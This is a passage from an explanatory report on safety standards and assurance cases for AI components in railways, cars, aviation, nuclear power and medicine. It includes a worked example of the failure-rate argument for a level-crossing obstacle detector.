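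Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify the choice during planning and agree it with the assessor. The entry's full title is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it covers only software that works out how to respond to a fault while the system is running. It therefore doesn't show that a pedestrian detector is acceptable at SIL 1. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle for such a detector, because developers have to check their code against a detailed specification, and nobody can write one for "pedestrian".

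A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. Voting on it ended on November 13, 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, sorts software into three technology classes taken from a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. IEC 61508 would apply to Class I by itself and to Class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it would cover only the hardware that runs the software.

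### How TR 5469 classes AI

ISO and the IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers who follow it classify an AI component by its role, which determines its usage level, and by how well they can assure its safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the crossing |
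|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, which can act on its output automatically | A camera network whose "clear" allows a green signal |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot trigger a decision | A network that tells staff the camera lens may be dirty |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the signal program |
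| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot | A language model that writes the lens-check program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The camera network, if a radar alone already meets the safety target |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A display of train times on a separate computer |

The same camera network can be at level A1 or level C, depending on how much protection the engineers claim it provides. If they improve the radar, they can claim less protection from the network and so lower its level without changing it.

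The technology class depends on the methods available:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component using existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

At levels A1 to C, developers of a Class I component follow the existing standards, and developers of a Class II component add the extra methods. The report gives no way to get a Class III component approved at those levels. At level D, developers of a component of any class only have to show that the AI is properly separated from the safety function.

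The report's main table permits learning during operation only at level D. A later passage is less strict and says that systems that keep learning should be "considered very carefully" before use at levels A to C.

A component's class can change as methods improve. If engineers extract a rule from a trained model and verify it, they can treat the rule as Class I. One component can also belong to several classes. The code libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The ACAS Xu networks could plausibly be Class II, since engineers have a table to test them against and have proved some of their properties. Engineers could reasonably disagree about which class a pedestrian detector belongs to.

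To justify putting a component in Class II, engineers consider three stages: gathering data, training the model and running it. For each stage they choose desirable properties, then methods that support those properties, then criteria for accepting the result. At the crossing, a property of the data might be that the pictures cover every season. The method could be to count the pictures by weather and time of day, and the criterion could be a minimum number for each combination. Calling a component Class II assumes that these methods reduce the risk enough, but somebody has to decide whether they do.

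Level D can also understate the risk. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand what is happening. A separate conventional system handles emergency shutdown, so the designers put the AI at level D. This is sound for the shutdown, but if the display wrongly showed a room as free of gas, an operator might walk in, and the shutdown system might not prevent the harm. The scheme fits a chatbot like Tessa even less well, because no separate safety function protects the user from bad advice.

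### Ladkin's criticism

TR 5469 gives only non-binding guidance. But *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that courts treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so mistakes in TR 5469's concepts could matter outside engineering.

Ladkin reads the report as dividing an AI system into a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. Some theorem provers work this way, but adaptive flight controllers don't. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could fly normally even if the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, and a wrong command from it could cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report's scheme does not cover such systems.

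The passages he quotes differ from the published text, which weakens part of the criticism. In the published version, the model is the structure of the calculation, and the numbers set during training hold most of the knowledge. An adaptive controller fits that description reasonably well. His conclusion still applies to controllers that learn in flight, because the main table allows learning at levels A to C only before use.

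Ladkin would describe a learned component by whether its subject is precise or vague, how accurate its answers are, and whether it can supply a chain of reasoning for them. Engineers would then list the questions the component has to answer for the rest of the system and argue that it answers them accurately. This narrows the job, so the crossing's network only has to tell whether anything is on one piece of track while a train approaches, not recognise obstacles in general.

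### The unfinished successor

TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts, is to replace the report's general guidance. BSI lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

Comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still describes the specification as under development. An abstract for a talk hosted by exida, a safety consultancy, says that the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether its methods suit the task or whether crucial ones "are still to be discovered".

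Engineers also disagree about how strict the specifications should be. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, criticizes people who feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". It also says that an engineer might one day have to defend a decision not to use AI that would have prevented an accident. Both concerns are reasonable, and a specification that demanded impossible evidence would not address the second.

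Because of the delay, the IEC may publish the third edition of IEC 61508 first, and developers of Class II software would then have to combine it with an unfinished document. Until that document is final, they can argue from first principles. The IET says British authorities accept this where no established standard applies, but it recommends caution where the consequences could be severe.

### Cars

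Carmakers have the most complete set of documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains what three of these documents cover. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components and is meant for use with the other two.

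ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Salay and colleagues had identified this gap in 2017, when the definition of a hazard required a malfunction. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with known hazardous situations, and they look for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. For Waymo, closed freeway lanes are now a known hazardous situation. Nobody knows how many hazardous situations remain undiscovered, so the manufacturer has to argue that its search was thorough enough.

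Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers begin with an assurance argument and a set of AI safety requirements before moving on to data and training. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources developers should use to derive these requirements, including the range of inputs, a safety analysis and weaknesses found during operation. Developers may therefore have to return to this first step if they find a weakness once the system is on the road.

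ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering all phases of development and deployment, but it doesn't mention learning in service or generative models, which leaves both questions open. A manufacturer whose cars changed their own neural networks on the road would have to explain why its earlier test results still applied.

The document is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists other standards that could apply, including one, still in preparation at the time, on verifying and validating AI.

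### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three levels of AI: AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more advanced automation. Its March 2024 guidance covers the first two levels, for models that developers train and freeze before approval. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for the same two levels and left generative models for later.

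The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing a document on how to develop and certify aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Mariani's *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2023) listed it as AS6983, an aerospace standard. It is now ARP6983, a recommended practice, and its European number is ED-324. In June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gave the end of the year as the planned publication date.

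Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which is a contractor's advice and not the regulator's policy. Adelard assumes that nuclear operators will use systems trained before deployment. Approving a system that keeps learning after deployment would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

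Adelard discusses generative models, including their use to summarise plant data for operators or draft safety documents. It is particularly concerned about models that write and test software, because off-the-shelf products will increasingly contain AI-generated code. A plant that never installs a language model could still buy a pump controller with such code in it. Engineers can at least read and test that code before use, which they cannot do with a summary that a model writes during an emergency.

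As a middle option between frozen models and unrestricted learning, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes to a device's AI, how they will test those changes and what harm the changes could do. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Reviewers approve the procedure for changing the device, but they don't vet the answers the device later gives. Devices that use generative AI are a harder case. The agency's advisers discussed them in November 2024 and discussed their use in mental health in November 2025.

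| Sector | Document | Learning in service | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Not mentioned in the summary of its scope | Not mentioned in the summary of its scope |
| Aviation, EU | EASA's guidance and proposal | No, developers freeze the model | Left for later |
| Nuclear power, UK | Adelard's study, which is not binding | Infeasible to assure in most cases | Possible uses in summaries, documents and software |
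| Medicine, US | FDA guidance on planned changes | Only within an approved plan | Under discussion in 2024 and 2025 |

### An assurance case for one hazard

None of these documents gives engineers a way to vet every generated answer. Engineers instead have to argue, in an assurance case, that harmful answers will be rare enough or that something else will prevent the harm. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers the part of the case about a learned component. It has six stages, shown here for the camera network.

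| Stage | What the engineers do at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Scoping | State what the network has to report, and what the radar and signal program do with the answer |
| Requirements | Set a limit on missed obstacles, and list the light and weather in which it applies |
| Data | Collect pictures for those conditions, and keep some out of training |
| Training | Record why they chose this network and how they trained it |
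| Verification | Test the finished network on obstacles it has not seen |
| Deployment | Check that the installed camera, position and software match those in the test |

Suppose that the signal turns green only if both the network and the radar report a clear track. Something is on the track during two train approaches a year, and the railway will accept at most one wrong green in 1,000 years. That is about 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, near the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The chance that both devices miss the same obstacle must then be at most

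(1/1,000) ÷ 2 = 1/2,000

The engineers allow the network to miss 1 obstacle in 100, and the radar to miss 1 in 20 of those the network misses.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one wrong green in 1,000 years | Both devices have to miss an obstacle: 2 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/1,000 a year | Records of obstacles at this crossing | A new school nearby could bring more people onto the track |
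| The network misses at most 1 obstacle in 100 | The test obstacles resemble real ones | 299 staged obstacles, none missed | Real obstacles may be harder to see, and the result applies only to this version |
| The radar misses at most 1 in 20 of the rest | The radar detects objects without having to recognise them | 59 obstacles that the network missed, all detected | A cyclist lying flat may be hard for both devices |
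| The signal is red unless both report a clear track | The program is short enough to check completely | Tests of all 16 input combinations, and a code review | A maintenance mode could override the program |

The engineers need at least 299 tests without a failure to support the first limit with 95% confidence, and at least 59 to support the second. They can then be at least 90% confident that both limits hold, provided that the tests represent real use.

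The radar test is the weak point. If the network misses only 1 obstacle in 100, the engineers would need about 5,900 staged obstacles to collect 59 misses. They will be tempted to produce misses faster, perhaps by smearing dirt on the lens. But the radar does not look through that lens, so it would detect those obstacles easily, and the engineers would learn little about obstacles that are hard for both devices. They could focus mostly on such obstacles, using dummies on the track in snow and darkness.

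For a chatbot, engineers would also need to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable templates for AI safety cases that address problems like this, including when there is no agreed right answer or when developers keep updating the model. Suppose the hazard is that a chatbot gives dieting advice to someone with an eating disorder. Its operator could claim that the chatbot does this no more often than trained helpline volunteers answering the same questions. Specialists would then judge both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

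Such a comparison replaces a perfect answer key with a standard that people already accept. Even so, the specialists may disagree, the volunteers may not be good enough, and the test questions may be easier than those that users ask. The case must also name the model version and list the tests that the operator must repeat before changing it. If Tessa's operators had worked under such a case, they would have needed a new argument to add a generative feature in 2022.

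### Whether the case becomes paperwork

A company can produce a long assurance case without learning anything about its product. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the danger that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave found in the official 2009 review that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise.

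AI could make this problem worse. A language model can write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in a few minutes, and Adelard expects that generative AI might draft safety cases, among other documents. Engineers may learn little from a text they only correct, as Alexander warned about hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, and he wanted shorter cases that concentrated on the main risks. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to record specific reasons why a claim might be false, which they call defeaters, and to answer each one or openly accept the doubt. One example is "The radar may miss a cyclist lying flat", which the crossing's engineers can investigate in an afternoon using a dummy.

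This is a good reply, but it depends on people who are willing to find problems. Evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents is thin, partly because companies that write good ones probably do other things well too. A regulator can still look for signs that a case had an effect, such as a design change or a delayed opening. An assessor can also test the crossing with a few obstacles, without telling the developers what they are, and check whether the signal stays red.
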